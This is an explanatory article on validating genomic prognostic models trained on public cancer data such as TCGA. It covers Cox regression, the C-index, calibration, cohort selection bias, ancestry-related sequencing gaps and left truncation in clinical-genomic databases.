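# Validating machine-learning prognostic models built on public cancer genomic data

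## What a genomic prognostic model is and what it must show

A genomic prognostic model estimates a cancer patient's risk of a future event, such as death or relapse, from molecular measurements of the tumour. Doctors have long made such estimates from age, stage (how far the cancer has spread) and grade (how abnormal its cells look under a microscope). Patients who are similar in these respects can still have very different outcomes, and researchers hope that gene activity in the tumour explains part of the difference. A good estimate might allow a patient at very low risk to skip chemotherapy, or help a trial recruit the patients most likely to relapse.

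Machine learning, which fits flexible statistical models to large amounts of data, has led to many more attempts to build prognostic models. *A Systematic Review on Machine Learning Techniques for Survival Analysis in Cancer* covers 196 studies published between 2007 and 2023, about three quarters of them from 2020 onwards. Very few such models have changed a patient's treatment. Much of the problem lies in the data and the testing, and many of the models are trained on the same dataset.

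### The Cancer Genome Atlas and gene expression data

The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) and the National Human Genome Research Institute began The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) in 2006 with a three-year pilot on brain, lung and ovarian cancer. The full project ran from 2009 to 2015 and brought the total to 11,160 patients with 33 cancer types. According to NCI's *The Cancer Genome Atlas Program (TCGA)*, the project yielded more than 20,000 samples of tumour and matched normal tissue and over 2.5 petabytes of data.

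According to *Multi-omics Data Integration, Interpretation, and Its Application*, the laboratories sequenced DNA to find mutations, counted extra and missing copies of genome segments, and mapped methylation, the chemical tags on DNA that help switch genes off. They also sequenced messenger RNA and microRNA (short RNA molecules that regulate genes) and measured a panel of proteins. The samples came with images of the tissue slides and basic clinical records.

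A model builder needs molecular measurements and outcomes for the same patients, and TCGA offers both to any researcher. Su, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Public omics data reuse in gastric cancer*, attribute the popularity of TCGA's 443-patient stomach cancer cohort to this link between molecular and clinical data. They searched PubMed for secondary analyses of public gastric cancer data and found 4,416 records from January 2019 to June 2026. That is about ten times the number of patients in the cohort, though not all of those records used TCGA.

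Most prognostic models start from gene expression, the amount of messenger RNA that a tumour makes from each gene. The data typically cover about 20,000 genes but only a few hundred patients per cancer type. With so many more genes than patients, an unconstrained regression can fit the development patients' outcomes perfectly even if every gene is noise. Genes that are truly associated with survival can also be so common that finding some proves little. In *Evaluating a Glioma Transcriptomic Signature Against a Clinical Reference Model*, Yasar, Yagin and colleagues (2026) screened 17,544 genes in 404 patients with glioma, a brain tumour, and found that 8,906 were associated with survival after correction for the number of genes tested.

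Yasar and colleagues also describe the usual way to turn such a table into a model. Researchers pick a biological theme, such as immune response or iron metabolism, and collect the genes related to it. They then fit a regression that penalizes large coefficients, which sets most of them to zero and leaves a short list of genes. The weighted sum of those genes' values is the patient's risk score. The researchers then split the patients at the median score and show that the survival curves of the two halves separate.

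### Censoring and the Cox model

Survival data are inherently incomplete. In TCGA's breast cancer group, 151 of 1,097 patients had died by the end of follow-up. The other 946 were alive at last contact, so their survival times are censored, meaning that only a minimum is known. Dropping the censored patients discards most of the data and keeps the people who died early. Counting them as long-term survivors makes the disease look milder than it is.

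The number of events available for fitting a model depends on its endpoint, the outcome it predicts. Only 10 of TCGA's 500 prostate cancer patients died during follow-up, too few to fit a model of overall survival (the time to death from any cause). But the cancer progressed in 93 of them, so the progression-free interval (the time until the cancer grows, returns or kills) is a more workable endpoint for this group.

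The standard way to use censored patients properly is the Cox model. It describes the hazard, the rate at which events occur at time t among patients who have not yet had one:

h(t|x) = h0(t) · exp(βx)

x stands for the patient's measurements and β for their coefficients. With many genes, βx is the sum β1x1 + β2x2 + …, which is the risk score. The baseline hazard h0(t) is the hazard of a patient whose score is zero. For a single gene, exp(β) is the hazard ratio, the factor that multiplies the event rate for each extra unit of expression. A coefficient of 0.69 gives a hazard ratio of 2, so each unit doubles the event rate. The model assumes this ratio is constant over time, but Yasar and colleagues found that the assumption failed in one of their own test cohorts.

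To estimate β, the fitting procedure goes through the deaths one at a time and compares the patient who died with everyone still under observation on that day. The coefficients that it returns maximise the product, over all deaths i, of

exp(βx_i) / Σ_j exp(βx_j)

where the sum runs over the patients j still under observation. A censored patient counts in the denominators until the day of last contact and then leaves. This is fair only if the patients who leave face the same future risk as similar patients who stay; if people stop coming to the clinic because they are too ill to travel, the model will underestimate risk.

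Only deaths add a term to the product, so the information in a dataset depends much more on the number of deaths than on the number of patients. The baseline hazard h0(t) cancels out of every fraction, so researchers can estimate β without estimating h0(t). Many publish only a list of genes and coefficients.

### From a score to an absolute risk

A list of coefficients can rank patients, but it cannot give a patient a probability. For that the model also needs S0(t), the share of patients with a score of zero who are still event-free at time t. The risk of an event by time t is then

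risk = 1 − S0(t)^exp(score)

Suppose that five-year baseline survival is 80% in one hospital and 90% in another, and that both use the same coefficients.

| Score | exp(score) | Five-year risk if S0 = 0.80 | Five-year risk if S0 = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | 0.50 | 10.5% | 5.1% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.7 | 2.01 | 36.2% | 19.1% |

The patient with a score of 0.7 has twice the hazard of the baseline patient in both hospitals. That patient's risk is 36% in the first and 19% in the second, which could well lead to different treatment. Doubling the hazard does not quite double the risk, because a risk cannot exceed 100%.

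To test a model fairly, researchers have to fix every part of the model beforehand. A model fixed in this way is called locked. Yasar and colleagues, for example, saved the coefficients, the statistics for scaling each gene and the baseline hazard to a file, and ran every later analysis from it.

### Computing a C-index by hand

The commonest measure of performance is the C-index, the share of comparable patient pairs that a model ranks correctly by risk. Take four patients:

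| Patient | Months of follow-up | Status | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | died | 1.2 |
| B | 14 | censored | 0.9 |
| C | 20 | died | 0.1 |
| D | 35 | died | 0.4 |

Four patients make six pairs. Patient A died at 8 months, when the other three were all alive, so A forms a comparable pair with each of them. A also has the highest score, so the model ranked all three pairs correctly. B can't be compared with C or D because B was last known to be alive at 14 months, and nobody knows whether B outlived either of them. In the remaining pair, C died before D but has the lower score, so the model ranked them wrongly. It got three of the four comparable pairs right, which gives a C-index of 0.75. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

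Adding 0.7 to every patient's log-hazard score doubles every predicted hazard but leaves the order of the patients, and so the C-index, unchanged. A model can therefore rank patients well and still give all of them the wrong probability. Calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates, needs to be checked separately.

### Risk, treatment benefit and proof

A high risk score does not tell a doctor which treatment will work. A prognostic marker tracks the patient's risk; a predictive marker tells who benefits more from a given treatment. The Cox model makes the distinction exact. Let z be 1 for patients who receive a drug and 0 for those who do not:

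h(t|x,z) = h0(t) · exp(β1x + β2z + β3xz)

The coefficient β1 is the marker's prognostic effect, and β3 is its predictive effect, which is how much the drug's effect on the hazard changes with the marker. If β3 is zero, the drug cuts everyone's hazard by the same factor.

Prognosis can still matter to the decision in that case. A drug with a hazard ratio of 0.75 lowers a 40% risk to about 32% and a 10% risk to about 7.6%, a reduction of eight percentage points for the high-risk patient and little more than two for the low-risk patient. But this calculation assumes the hazard ratio is 0.75 for both patients, which is hard to confirm with TCGA data. Doctors chose the TCGA patients' treatments, often giving the most intensive ones to the sickest, and Su and colleagues list limited treatment detail among the weaknesses of the stomach cohort. Randomised trials provide the most reliable estimates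 of β3.

Even a purely prognostic claim needs testing on patients whose data weren't used to build the model. The easy way is to use a held-out split, fitting the model on some TCGA patients and testing it on the rest. But both groups come from the same hospitals, laboratories and years, so any quirk of the dataset that helped the model in fitting will help it again in the test. External validation tests the unchanged model on patients from other places, periods or laboratories.

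*Development and External Evaluation of Hypoxia-Related Prognostic Signatures* describes two scores for head and neck cancer, based on 32 and 13 genes linked to low oxygen in tumours. Researchers fitted the scores on 514 TCGA patients, 217 of whom had died, and locked the genes and coefficients before applying them to 270 outside patients, 94 of whom had died. Both scores were still associated with survival in the outside patients, but they ranked patients only modestly well. Neither association remained statistically significant after adjustment for clinical variables, and the study gave no evidence that either score predicts benefit from treatment.

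A test that doctors might order needs evidence of analytical validity, clinical validity and clinical utility. Analytical validity means that the test measures accurately, so the same tumour should get nearly the same score a week later or in another laboratory. Clinical validity means that the result tracks the outcome in the patients the test is intended for. Clinical utility means that using the test improves patients' outcomes. A score can have analytical and clinical validity but still lack clinical utility, for instance if it mostly repeats what the doctor already knows from the cancer's stage.

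*Age‐Associated Four‐Gene Prognostic Signature in Breast Cancer* derived a four-gene score from TCGA and found partial support for it, with coefficients unchanged, in METABRIC, a separate breast cancer dataset. According to the paper, the score still lacks a standard assay that works across laboratory platforms, a transferable cut-off, calibration in independent cohorts, prospective validation, and evidence that it improves decisions beyond existing markers.

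### How often researchers run these tests

Jennings, Broad and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Cancer Prognosis*, found 48 studies of models that predict overall survival from digitised slides of tumour tissue combined with large-scale molecular data, always including gene expression. All were published since 2017. The review examined the best-performing model in each study. Four were Cox regressions with machine-learning steps for selecting variables, 13 used older machine-learning methods such as random forests (averages over many decision trees), and 31 used deep neural networks. Of the 31 networks, 25 kept a Cox-type objective, with the network's output in place of βx.

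All 48 studies used TCGA, 47 of them for training. Cohorts ranged from 63 to 11,160 patients. No study justified its sample size, and 26 did not report the number of events. Some of the others had very few deaths for the number of candidate variables. One colon cancer model started from 20,344 variables in 199 patients, of whom 32 had died, and a stomach cancer model started from 30,000 variables and 12 deaths.

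Every study tested its model internally, 44 of them by cross-validation, in which each part of the dataset is used in turn as the test set. The internal C-index, which 39 studies reported, ranged from 0.550 to 0.857. Only five studies validated the combined model externally, with C-indices from 0.583 to 0.778; four more externally validated only a version that used one type of data. The two ranges describe different sets of models, and picking the best model from each study raises the internal figures, so the gap between the ranges does not measure how much internal testing overstates performance.

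Even five is a generous count. In two of the five, a model trained at least partly on TCGA was tested on patients from the Clinical Proteomic Tumor Analysis Consortium, another US research programme. Two others used different cancer types within TCGA as the external test, and the fifth trained on patients from a Shanghai hospital and tested on TCGA.

Four studies assessed calibration and five had external validation, but none of the 48 combined models had both. Seven studies ran decision curve analysis, which weighs the patients a model would rightly send for treatment against those it would send needlessly. These seven included all four that assessed calibration and none of the five with external validation.

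Jennings and colleagues rated every study at high or unclear risk of bias using PROBAST+AI, a structured set of questions for judging prediction models. Some of these ratings reflect incomplete reporting more than bad practice. For example, 18 studies did not describe their patients at all, which alone rules out a low-risk rating. The statistical analyses are harder to excuse, since 45 studies had a high risk of bias in that area.

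The benefit of combining data types was also modest. Of the 34 studies that compared combined models with models using a single data type, 33 found the combined model better, often by a small margin. The exception, MultiSurv, reached 0.787 with slides and molecular data together and 0.809 with clinical variables alone. This matters for cost because hospitals already hold the clinical variables, but some health services, such as the UK's National Health Service, do not routinely sequence RNA.

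The search behind these figures ended on 12 August 2024. Newer counts cover related topics. Yasar and colleagues searched the abstracts of 515 records on glioma signatures up to August 2026, and Su and colleagues did the same for the 100 most recent records on gastric cancer prognosis up to June 2026. *Beyond pCR Prediction* assesses 102 studies, read in full, that use AI to tailor breast cancer treatment given before surgery; 89 had a high risk of bias.

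| Count | Studies or records | External validation | Calibration | Decision curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jennings and colleagues, full text | 48 | 5 (10%) | 4 (8%) | 7 (15%) |
| Yasar and colleagues, abstracts | 515 | not counted | 8.7% | 4.5% |
| Su and colleagues, abstracts | 100 | 46% | 36% | 33% |
| *Beyond pCR Prediction*, full text | 102 | 52 (51%) | 19 (19%) | 44 (43%) |

The higher percentages for gastric cancer are weak evidence of progress. That sample includes clinical, imaging and cost-effectiveness studies as well as genomic ones, and a mention in an abstract does not show that the researchers did the analysis well. The glioma figures are lower bounds, because a study may report calibration only in its full text. Still, only five of the 515 glioma records mentioned a comparison with a clinical model, and four of those five were about features of medical scans, not gene signatures.

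## Defining the intended patients and checking whether TCGA represents them

A model can perform well in one group of patients and badly in another, so calling it "valid" means little until its developers specify the intended patients, setting and use. *Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) recommends defining these first and then choosing data that match. Jennings and colleagues reviewed cancer models and found that developers often did the reverse, taking their patient population from whatever data were available.

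### Writing an intended-use statement

An intended-use statement specifies which patients the model is for, when doctors will use it, which decision it informs, how far ahead it predicts, and under which treatment. For a model in lung adenocarcinoma, the commonest type of lung cancer, it might read:

> The model is for adults with stage I lung adenocarcinoma whose surgeon has removed the whole tumour. At the first clinic visit after surgery, it estimates the risk of recurrence or death within five years if the patient has no further cancer treatment. Doctors and patients use the estimate to decide whether the patient should have chemotherapy.

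Each part of the statement places a demand on the data, and TCGA's lung adenocarcinoma cohort meets only some of them.

| Part of the statement | What the data must contain | TCGA lung adenocarcinoma |
|---|---|---|
| Patients: stage I, tumour removed | Enough such patients, with enough events | 279 stage I patients |
| Moment: first visit after surgery | Only information available by that visit | Tissue from the operation, so a fair match |
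| Decision: chemotherapy or not | A record of who received it | Incomplete treatment records |
| Horizon: five years | Many patients followed for five years | Median follow-up of 21.6 months |
| Treatment: none after surgery | Untreated patients, or a way to adjust | Incomplete treatment records |

It is easy to leave treatment out of the definition of the intended patients. A doctor deciding on chemotherapy needs to know the patient's risk without it. If some patients in the development data had chemotherapy, the model instead estimates risk under whatever treatment their doctors gave. If chemotherapy worked well for the patients with the most aggressive tumours, their recorded death rate would be fairly low. The model would then estimate a low risk for similar patients, and a doctor could take that as a reason to withhold chemotherapy from them.

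Sperrin and colleagues use T-MACS to show why the location of a validation study matters. The model estimates the chance of a heart attack in people who arrive at an emergency department with chest pain. Its developers used data from one Manchester hospital and tested it in others in the same city, which is good evidence for using it in Manchester. It would need a new test for a London hospital, and a later study in Australia and New Zealand adds little evidence for either city. Sperrin and colleagues also argue that a model may not need external validation if its development data already represent the intended patients, the dataset is large, and the internal testing is thorough. Models developed on TCGA can rarely skip external validation on these grounds, because no clinic receives its patients the way TCGA did.

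### How patients entered TCGA

TCGA was designed mainly to catalogue the molecular changes in tumours, not to follow a representative group of patients. Its tumours came from 161 hospitals and tissue banks around the world, which supplied whatever suitable samples they had, so its patients are a convenience sample rather than a consecutive series. They were diagnosed between 1978 and 2013, with a median year of 2009.

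With few exceptions, TCGA accepted only fresh-frozen samples from untreated first primary tumours (the original growth, not a metastasis). Patients also needed to have had surgery to remove the tumour, which excluded many whose cancer had already spread and many who were too frail for an operation. Requiring frozen tissue probably also favoured large tumours, since pathologists need most of a small one for the diagnosis.

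Melanoma, a skin cancer, is the main exception to TCGA's focus on primary tumours. Only 103 of its 470 samples are primary tumours; 296 come from nearby lymph nodes and 68 from distant metastases. The clinical records start at the original diagnosis, which may be years before the metastasis was removed. Patients who died in between could not enter the dataset, so survival counted from diagnosis looks too long. TCGA's data curators advise restricting melanoma survival analyses mainly to the 103 primary tumours.

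### Comparing TCGA with cancer registries

*Characteristics of The Cancer Genome Atlas cases* (Wang, Steensma and colleagues, 2018) compares the TCGA patients with two sets of US registry data. For age, sex, stage and survival, it uses patients diagnosed from 2010 to 2013 in SEER, a group of registries that covers about 28% of the US population. For race, it uses the combined registries of the North American Association of Central Cancer Registries, which cover nearly everyone in the country.

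After adjustment for cancer type, TCGA patients were 3.9 years younger on average (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 6.2). This may be because academic centres, which supplied most of the tissue, see younger patients and recruit them into research more readily. The stage distribution differed in 25 of the 26 cancers with stage data, but not always in the same direction.

| Cancer | Stage I, TCGA | Stage I, registry | Stage IV, TCGA | Stage IV, registry |
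|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung adenocarcinoma | 54.3% | 22.8% | 5.1% | 53.9% |
| Pancreas | 11.5% | 9.3% | 2.8% | 52.3% |
| Breast | 17.1% | 49.5% | 1.9% | 5.8% |
| Bladder | 0.5% | 51.9% | 33.2% | 14.5% |
| Head and neck | 6.0% | 22.4% | 59.6% | 48.5% |

TCGA's lung and pancreatic cancer patients had much earlier disease than patients in general, as its surgery requirement would suggest. But its bladder cancer cohort has almost no stage I patients, who make up half of the registry's cases. TCGA patients therefore do not always have milder disease than those seen in a clinic.

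### What the stage mix does to average risk

Suppose that patients with lung adenocarcinoma have a three-year risk of death of 20% in stage I, 40% in stage II, 60% in stage III and 85% in stage IV. The figures are illustrative, and they are the same in TCGA and in the registry. The average risk still differs, because each stage counts in proportion to its share of the patients:

TCGA: 0.543 × 20 + 0.241 × 40 + 0.165 × 60 + 0.051 × 85 ≈ 35%

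Registry: 0.228 × 20 + 0.075 × 40 + 0.158 × 60 + 0.539 × 85 ≈ 63%

A model that includes stage could give correct risks in both groups. A gene score that leaves stage out takes its baseline from TCGA, so its predictions centre on about 35% unless the genes reflect the difference in stage. If it were used on all newly diagnosed patients, it could be too optimistic by up to 28 percentage points on average.

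But the test described above is meant only for patients who have had surgery, so the registry is the wrong comparator. Surgeons rarely operate on stage IV lung cancer, and more than half of the registry's patients would therefore never be candidates for the test. The table repeats the calculation without the later stages. It also gives the C-index of stage alone, which is the share of pairs in which the patient who died within three years had a higher stage than the one who survived, with ties counting half.

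| Stages included | Average risk, TCGA | Average risk, registry | C-index of stage, TCGA | C-index of stage, registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I to IV | 35% | 63% | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| I to III | 32% | 37% | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| I and II | 26% | 25% | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The difference in average risk almost disappears without stages III and IV. TCGA is a poor match for all newly diagnosed lung adenocarcinoma patients, but its stage mix may suit a test for patients who have had surgery quite well. The best comparison group would be registry patients who had surgery, because a registry's stage I group also includes people too ill for it.

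The last two columns show that the C-index can change even if the model and the stage-specific risks do not. The full registry has many patients at very high or very low risk, who are easy to rank against each other. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) shows when to expect this. If the model's variables are causes of the outcome and only their distribution differs between two places, a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated but its C-index generally changes. In that case, a different C-index in a new hospital is not a concern by itself, but a marked change in calibration needs explaining.

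van Amsterdam checked the idea against 1,170 external tests of 342 cardiovascular models and found that the C-index of prognostic models did vary more between studies than that of diagnostic ones. Only 16 of those tests were of diagnostic models, so the comparison is weak support for a result that rests mainly on the mathematics.

### When selection changes the coefficients

The example assumed that a stage III patient faces the same risk in TCGA as anywhere else. If surgeons operate only on the fitter stage III patients, the stage III patients in TCGA will live longer than typical ones. A model fitted to TCGA will then give stage III too small a coefficient.

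Wang and colleagues' survival figures are consistent with this kind of selection. They compared the average number of months that patients lived during the first year after diagnosis. In lung adenocarcinoma, this was 11.3 in TCGA and 8.3 in the registry, a gap of 3.0 months. Adjusting for age, sex, race and stage removed most of the gap, leaving 0.48 months (0.28 to 0.69). In liver cancer, the gap was 3.2 months before adjustment and 1.77 afterwards. After adjustment, TCGA patients lived significantly longer in 27 of the 33 cancers. Better care at academic centres could explain part of the remaining difference, as could fitness for surgery, which the adjustment did not include.

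A coefficient can also change because a gene is more prognostic in some patients than in others. If a score had a hazard ratio of 2 per unit in stages I to III and no effect in stage IV, a Cox model fitted to TCGA's lung adenocarcinoma patients, only 5% of whom had stage IV disease, would give a single hazard ratio close to 2. That estimate would be wrong for the 54% of registry patients with stage IV disease.

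Some variables predict the outcome without causing it. Yellow fingers, van Amsterdam's example, are associated with lung cancer because smoking causes both. The risk for people with yellow fingers depends on how many people have them for other reasons, so both calibration and the C-index can change in a different group of patients. Many genes in prognostic scores may work like this, marking an aggressive tumour subtype without making it aggressive. If the subtype's frequency changes, the risk at a given expression level can change too.

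### Measuring the gap and reweighting

Sperrin and colleagues use the term "validation gap" for a difference between the patients a model is tested on and the patients doctors will use it for. A simple check is to tabulate age, stage and other risk factors for the two groups side by side, as Wang and colleagues did. A more formal check is a membership model, a regression that predicts from these variables whether a patient comes from the dataset or the target population. If the model can't distinguish the two groups (a C-index near 0.5), they are similar in the variables measured.

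If they differ, researchers can reweight the dataset so that it resembles the target. Each patient's weight is the share of similar patients in the target divided by their share in the dataset. To make TCGA's lung adenocarcinoma cohort match the registry by stage, a stage I patient would count as 22.8/54.3 = 0.42 of a person and a stage IV patient as 53.9/5.1, or more than 10 people. The 26 stage IV patients would then carry over half of the total weight. The usual formula for the effective sample size is

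n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

where w is each patient's weight. Here it gives about 85, although the cohort has 514 patients with a known stage.

Reweighting also can't replace patients who are missing from the dataset. TCGA's 26 stage IV patients had surgery, unlike most people with stage IV lung cancer, so giving them a weight of 10 only makes the results depend more heavily on these unusual cases. A dataset that includes patients who didn't have surgery would be better.

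### Endpoints and follow-up

Even with the right patients, a dataset may lack the outcome specified in the intended-use statement. TCGA recorded outcomes as a secondary task, and hospitals could submit follow-up as little as one year after enrolment. Median follow-up across TCGA is 22.1 months, ranging from about 12 months in glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, to 48 in chromophobe kidney cancer. Five-year risk estimates in most cohorts therefore depend on a minority of patients. The problem is particularly serious in breast cancer, because the least aggressive subtype may take ten years or more to return and half of the patients have under 28 months of follow-up.

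TCGA's curators later merged the clinical files into one standard dataset with four endpoints: overall survival, progression-free interval, disease-specific survival (time until death from the cancer) and disease-free interval (time until the cancer returns in a patient who was disease-free after treatment). They could often only approximate disease-specific survival, because the records did not always confirm the cause of death. For the progression-free interval, they counted any new tumour as an event, including 797 of unrecorded type.

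They then rated each endpoint for each cancer by the number of events and the length of follow-up.

| Cancers | Overall survival | Progression-free interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bladder, cervix, colon, oesophagus, head and neck, papillary kidney, both main lung types, ovary, pancreas, sarcoma, stomach, endometrium | Recommended | Recommended |
| Glioblastoma, clear-cell kidney, liver, bile duct, adrenal cortex, mesothelioma, melanoma of the skin and of the eye, uterine carcinosarcoma | Recommended | Recommended |
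| Breast, prostate, thyroid, rectum, lower-grade glioma | With caution | Recommended |
| Testis, thymoma | Not recommended | Recommended |
| Chromophobe kidney | With caution | With caution |
| Diffuse large B-cell lymphoma | Not recommended | With caution |
| Acute myeloid leukaemia | Recommended | No data |
| Phaeochromocytoma and paraganglioma (rare hormone-producing tumours) | Not recommended | Not recommended |

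The curators recommend all four endpoints without reservation only for the 13 cancers in the first row. Overall survival calls for caution in breast and prostate cancer because so few patients died during follow-up. The ratings apply to whole cohorts, so a model for a subgroup, such as stage I patients, needs a count of the events in that subgroup.

The choice of endpoint can determine whether a real effect is visible. Patients whose breast tumours lack the oestrogen receptor are known to do worse. In TCGA this difference is clear in the progression-free interval (p = 0.005) but not in overall survival (p = 0.097), so a researcher who used only overall survival might have dismissed a well-established marker.

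Outcome records also differ between hospitals. The largest contributor of breast tumours supplied 150 patients, who died at 2.83 times the rate of patients from the smaller contributors, but their cancers progressed at almost the same rate (hazard ratio 0.93). Much more lethal cancers should also progress sooner, so the hospital plausibly recorded follow-up differently. Such differences can also inflate a model's performance in internal testing.

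### Treatment then and now

No TCGA patient was diagnosed after 2013, and treatment has changed a great deal since. From about 2015, drugs that help the immune system attack tumours became part of routine care for lung cancer and several other cancers. A risk estimated from TCGA is therefore the risk under older treatment, which may not be what a patient today wants to know.

In survival models fitted to 28,079 US patients who started treatment between 2011 and mid-2020, a more recent year of first treatment was associated with longer survival in most of the 16 cancers, after adjustment for many other variables. Part of this association may reflect better diagnosis or other changes in who received treatment.

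If a new drug cuts every patient's hazard by the same factor, the model still ranks patients in the same order but overestimates their risk. With a hazard ratio of 0.6, a three-year risk of 60% falls to 1 − 0.40^0.6, or 42%. Recalibrating the model by re-estimating its baseline from recent patients can correct the overestimate.

If the drug helps some patients much more than others, their ranking by risk can change too. Take two patients with three-year risks of 60% and 50% under the old treatment. Suppose the drug has a hazard ratio of 0.4 in the first patient, whose tumour contains many immune cells, and has no effect in the second. The first patient's risk falls to 31%, while the second's stays at 50%. An immune gene associated with higher risk in the old data may now be associated with lower risk, and updating the model's baseline would not correct the gene's coefficient.

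Treatment varied even within TCGA. Median survival in its glioblastoma cohort was 12.6 months, compared with reported medians of 12.1 months under the older standard care and 14.6 months when patients also received the drug temozolomide. The cohort therefore probably includes some patients who received temozolomide and some who did not. TCGA holds some treatment data for 32 of its 33 cancers, but hospitals did not have to supply them, and the curators left treatment out of the standard dataset. Developers who want to predict risk under one specific treatment will often need another source. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that favourable results in one external test cannot establish that a model is valid, because patients and measurements keep changing.

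### Ancestry and the quality of the data

Wang and colleagues found that the racial make-up of TCGA differed from that of US cancer patients in 13 of the 18 cancers they could compare. Black patients were significantly underrepresented in eight of them. They made up 3.4% of stomach cancer patients in TCGA and 16.1% in the registry. In breast cancer they were overrepresented, at 18.3% in TCGA and 11.8% in the registry. Asian, American Indian and Alaska Native patients, counted together, made up 43.9% of TCGA's liver cancer cohort but 8.3% of registry cases. TCGA also collected tissue outside the United States, so a US registry may not be the natural comparator for that cohort.

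These percentages depend on how many patients have a recorded race. In prostate cancer, Wang and colleagues counted 7 Black men among the 156 patients whose race was recorded, or 4.5%. Race was missing for the other 344. Brazel, Kumar and colleagues counted 51 among 484, or 11%, in *Do publicly available OncoGenomic databases represent the population?* Both figures are below the 16% in national statistics, but by very different amounts. Brazel and colleagues also found that Hispanic patients made up 5% of TCGA but 8% of US cancer cases.

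TCGA's stomach cohort has only 13 patients recorded as Black. At the cohort's overall death rate, about five of them would have died during follow-up, which is far too few to check whether a model works in this group. Reweighting these patients to match the registry would correct their share of the cohort but would not add any deaths.

Differences in gene activity between populations can also distort a score. *Comprehensive Analysis of Genetic Ancestry and Its Molecular Correlates in Cancer* (2020) examined mutations, methylation and RNA in 10,678 TCGA patients and found hundreds of genes that differed by ancestry, even after adjusting for cancer subtype and for technical artefacts that correlated with ancestry. Most differences were specific to a tissue but not to cancer. If a prognostic score includes such a gene, everyone in one group may score higher or lower for reasons unrelated to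 their tumour.

The technical quality of TCGA's DNA data also differs by ancestry. Mayo Clinic's *Racial disparities discovered among genomic sequencing data* (2022) compares patients of African and European ancestry in seven TCGA cancers. In six of them (breast, prostate, lung, uterine, kidney and colon), laboratories had sequenced the protein-coding DNA of patients with African ancestry at significantly lower depth, which is the number of times the machine reads each position. A mutation present in 10% of a sample's DNA should appear in about 10 of 100 reads but only about 3 of 30, and a mutation seen in only 3 reads is easy to mistake for an error.

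The abstract of the underlying study, *Lower Exome Sequencing Coverage of Ancestrally African Patients* (2021), attributes the coverage gap in three cancers to laboratories sequencing most patients of European ancestry in early batches at high depth and most patients of African ancestry in later batches at much lower depth. The cause in the other three cancers is unknown. Even at similar depth, patients of African ancestry had more positions with too few reads, probably because the laboratories' DNA-capture kits relied on a reference genome of mainly European origin. TCGA therefore misses more of these patients' mutations.

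This finding concerns DNA, so it does not show that RNA-based scores have the same fault, but it matters directly for models that use mutations. Such a model might associate few detected mutations with poor outcomes, when some of those patients had mutations that shallower sequencing missed. Developers can compare sequencing depth between groups and batches before fitting a model.

### Larger clinical-genomic databases

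Several newer databases combine tumour sequencing from routine care with patients' medical records. The American Association for Cancer Research runs Project GENIE, a public registry of sequencing results from 20 cancer centres in several countries. The registry's January 2026 release contains 271,837 samples from 227,696 patients, about 20 times as many patients as TCGA, according to cBioPortal's *Genie News* (2026). A commercial database from Flatiron Health and Foundation Medicine covers more than 300 cancer-related genes and draws on about 280 US cancer clinics, according to *Penalized regression for left‐truncated and right‐censored survival data*.

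Both have more recent patients than TCGA, and the commercial database has detailed treatment records. But they mainly record DNA changes in a few hundred genes, and a score based on gene expression needs RNA data. Researchers can use them to see how patients of a given stage fare under current treatment, but usually not to test an expression score.

GENIE's patients are not a random sample either. Brazel and colleagues found a median age of 62 in the US part of the registry, against 66 for all US cancer patients, and 5% of its pancreatic cancer patients were Black, against 13% nationally. In *Addressing racial and ethnic disparities in AACR project GENIE*, Sweeney, Lavery and colleagues (2023) describe the registry as a network of academic referral centres and dispute an earlier critique of its racial balance. The critics, Cheung, Niemierko and colleagues (2023), maintain in *Reply to* that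 it may not reflect the distribution of cancers in the general US population. The disagreement is partly about statistical power and does not change the advice to compare the registry with the intended patients before using it.

A less obvious bias comes from the date of sequencing. Patients enter these databases only when a laboratory sequences their tumour, which may be long after diagnosis, and those who die first never appear. This is called left truncation. Suppose 200 patients have the same outlook, with 30% dying in the first year and another 20% in the second. Half have their tumour sequenced at diagnosis and half are due for sequencing a year later. Of the second half, 30 die before the test, so the database holds 170 patients. By the end of the second year 70 of these have died, giving an apparent two-year survival of 59% when the true figure is 50%.

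The standard remedy is delayed entry, which counts patients as under observation only from the date of their test. In the first year the database has 100 patients at risk and 30 deaths, so 70% survive. In the second year it has 140 at risk and 40 deaths, so 71.4% survive. Multiplying the two gives 50%, the correct answer. In a Cox model, delayed entry leaves patients out of the denominators until their test date.

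Delayed entry works only if the timing of the test is unrelated to the patient's prognosis, but doctors often order sequencing because the cancer has got worse. Suppose that only 35 of the 70 survivors in the late-tested half are tested, because they have relapsed, and that all 20 of that half's second-year deaths occur among them. There are then 105 patients at risk and 40 deaths in the second year. The estimated two-year survival falls to 43%, so the correction has replaced an overestimate with an underestimate.

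Kehl, Schrag and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Temporal Selection Bias in Genomic Testing*, measured this in 4,777 patients at one US cancer centre. The rank correlation between time to testing and survival, which is zero if the two are unrelated, was −0.18 (−0.21 to −0.15), so patients tested later tended to have shorter survival. The correlation was between −0.16 and −0.24 among patients first diagnosed at stage I, II or III, and 0.01 at stage IV. This is consistent with people with early disease being tested after a relapse. Models that predict recurrence in early-stage cancer, the most common purpose of a test after surgery, are therefore especially exposed to this bias.

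The same effect appears in models fitted to 28,079 US patients. A longer gap between first treatment and genomic testing was among the strongest predictors of death, although the delay itself probably harmed few patients. Including such a variable will improve the C-index, but only by adding information about how patients entered the database, which a doctor seeing a new patient cannot use.

Kehl and colleagues recommend calculating the correlation in any such dataset and, if it differs from zero, using methods that model the link between testing and survival. A simpler safeguard is to repeat the analysis under different entry rules. *CBFB mutations predict endocrine therapy benefit in estrogen receptor–positive breast cancer* did this in MSK-CHORD, a clinical sequencing cohort. It first moved each patient's entry to the sequencing date and excluded those whose treatment had ended before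 then. It then repeated the analysis using only patients who started treatment after sequencing, whose entry dates needed no such correction.

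## Handling missing clinical and molecular data

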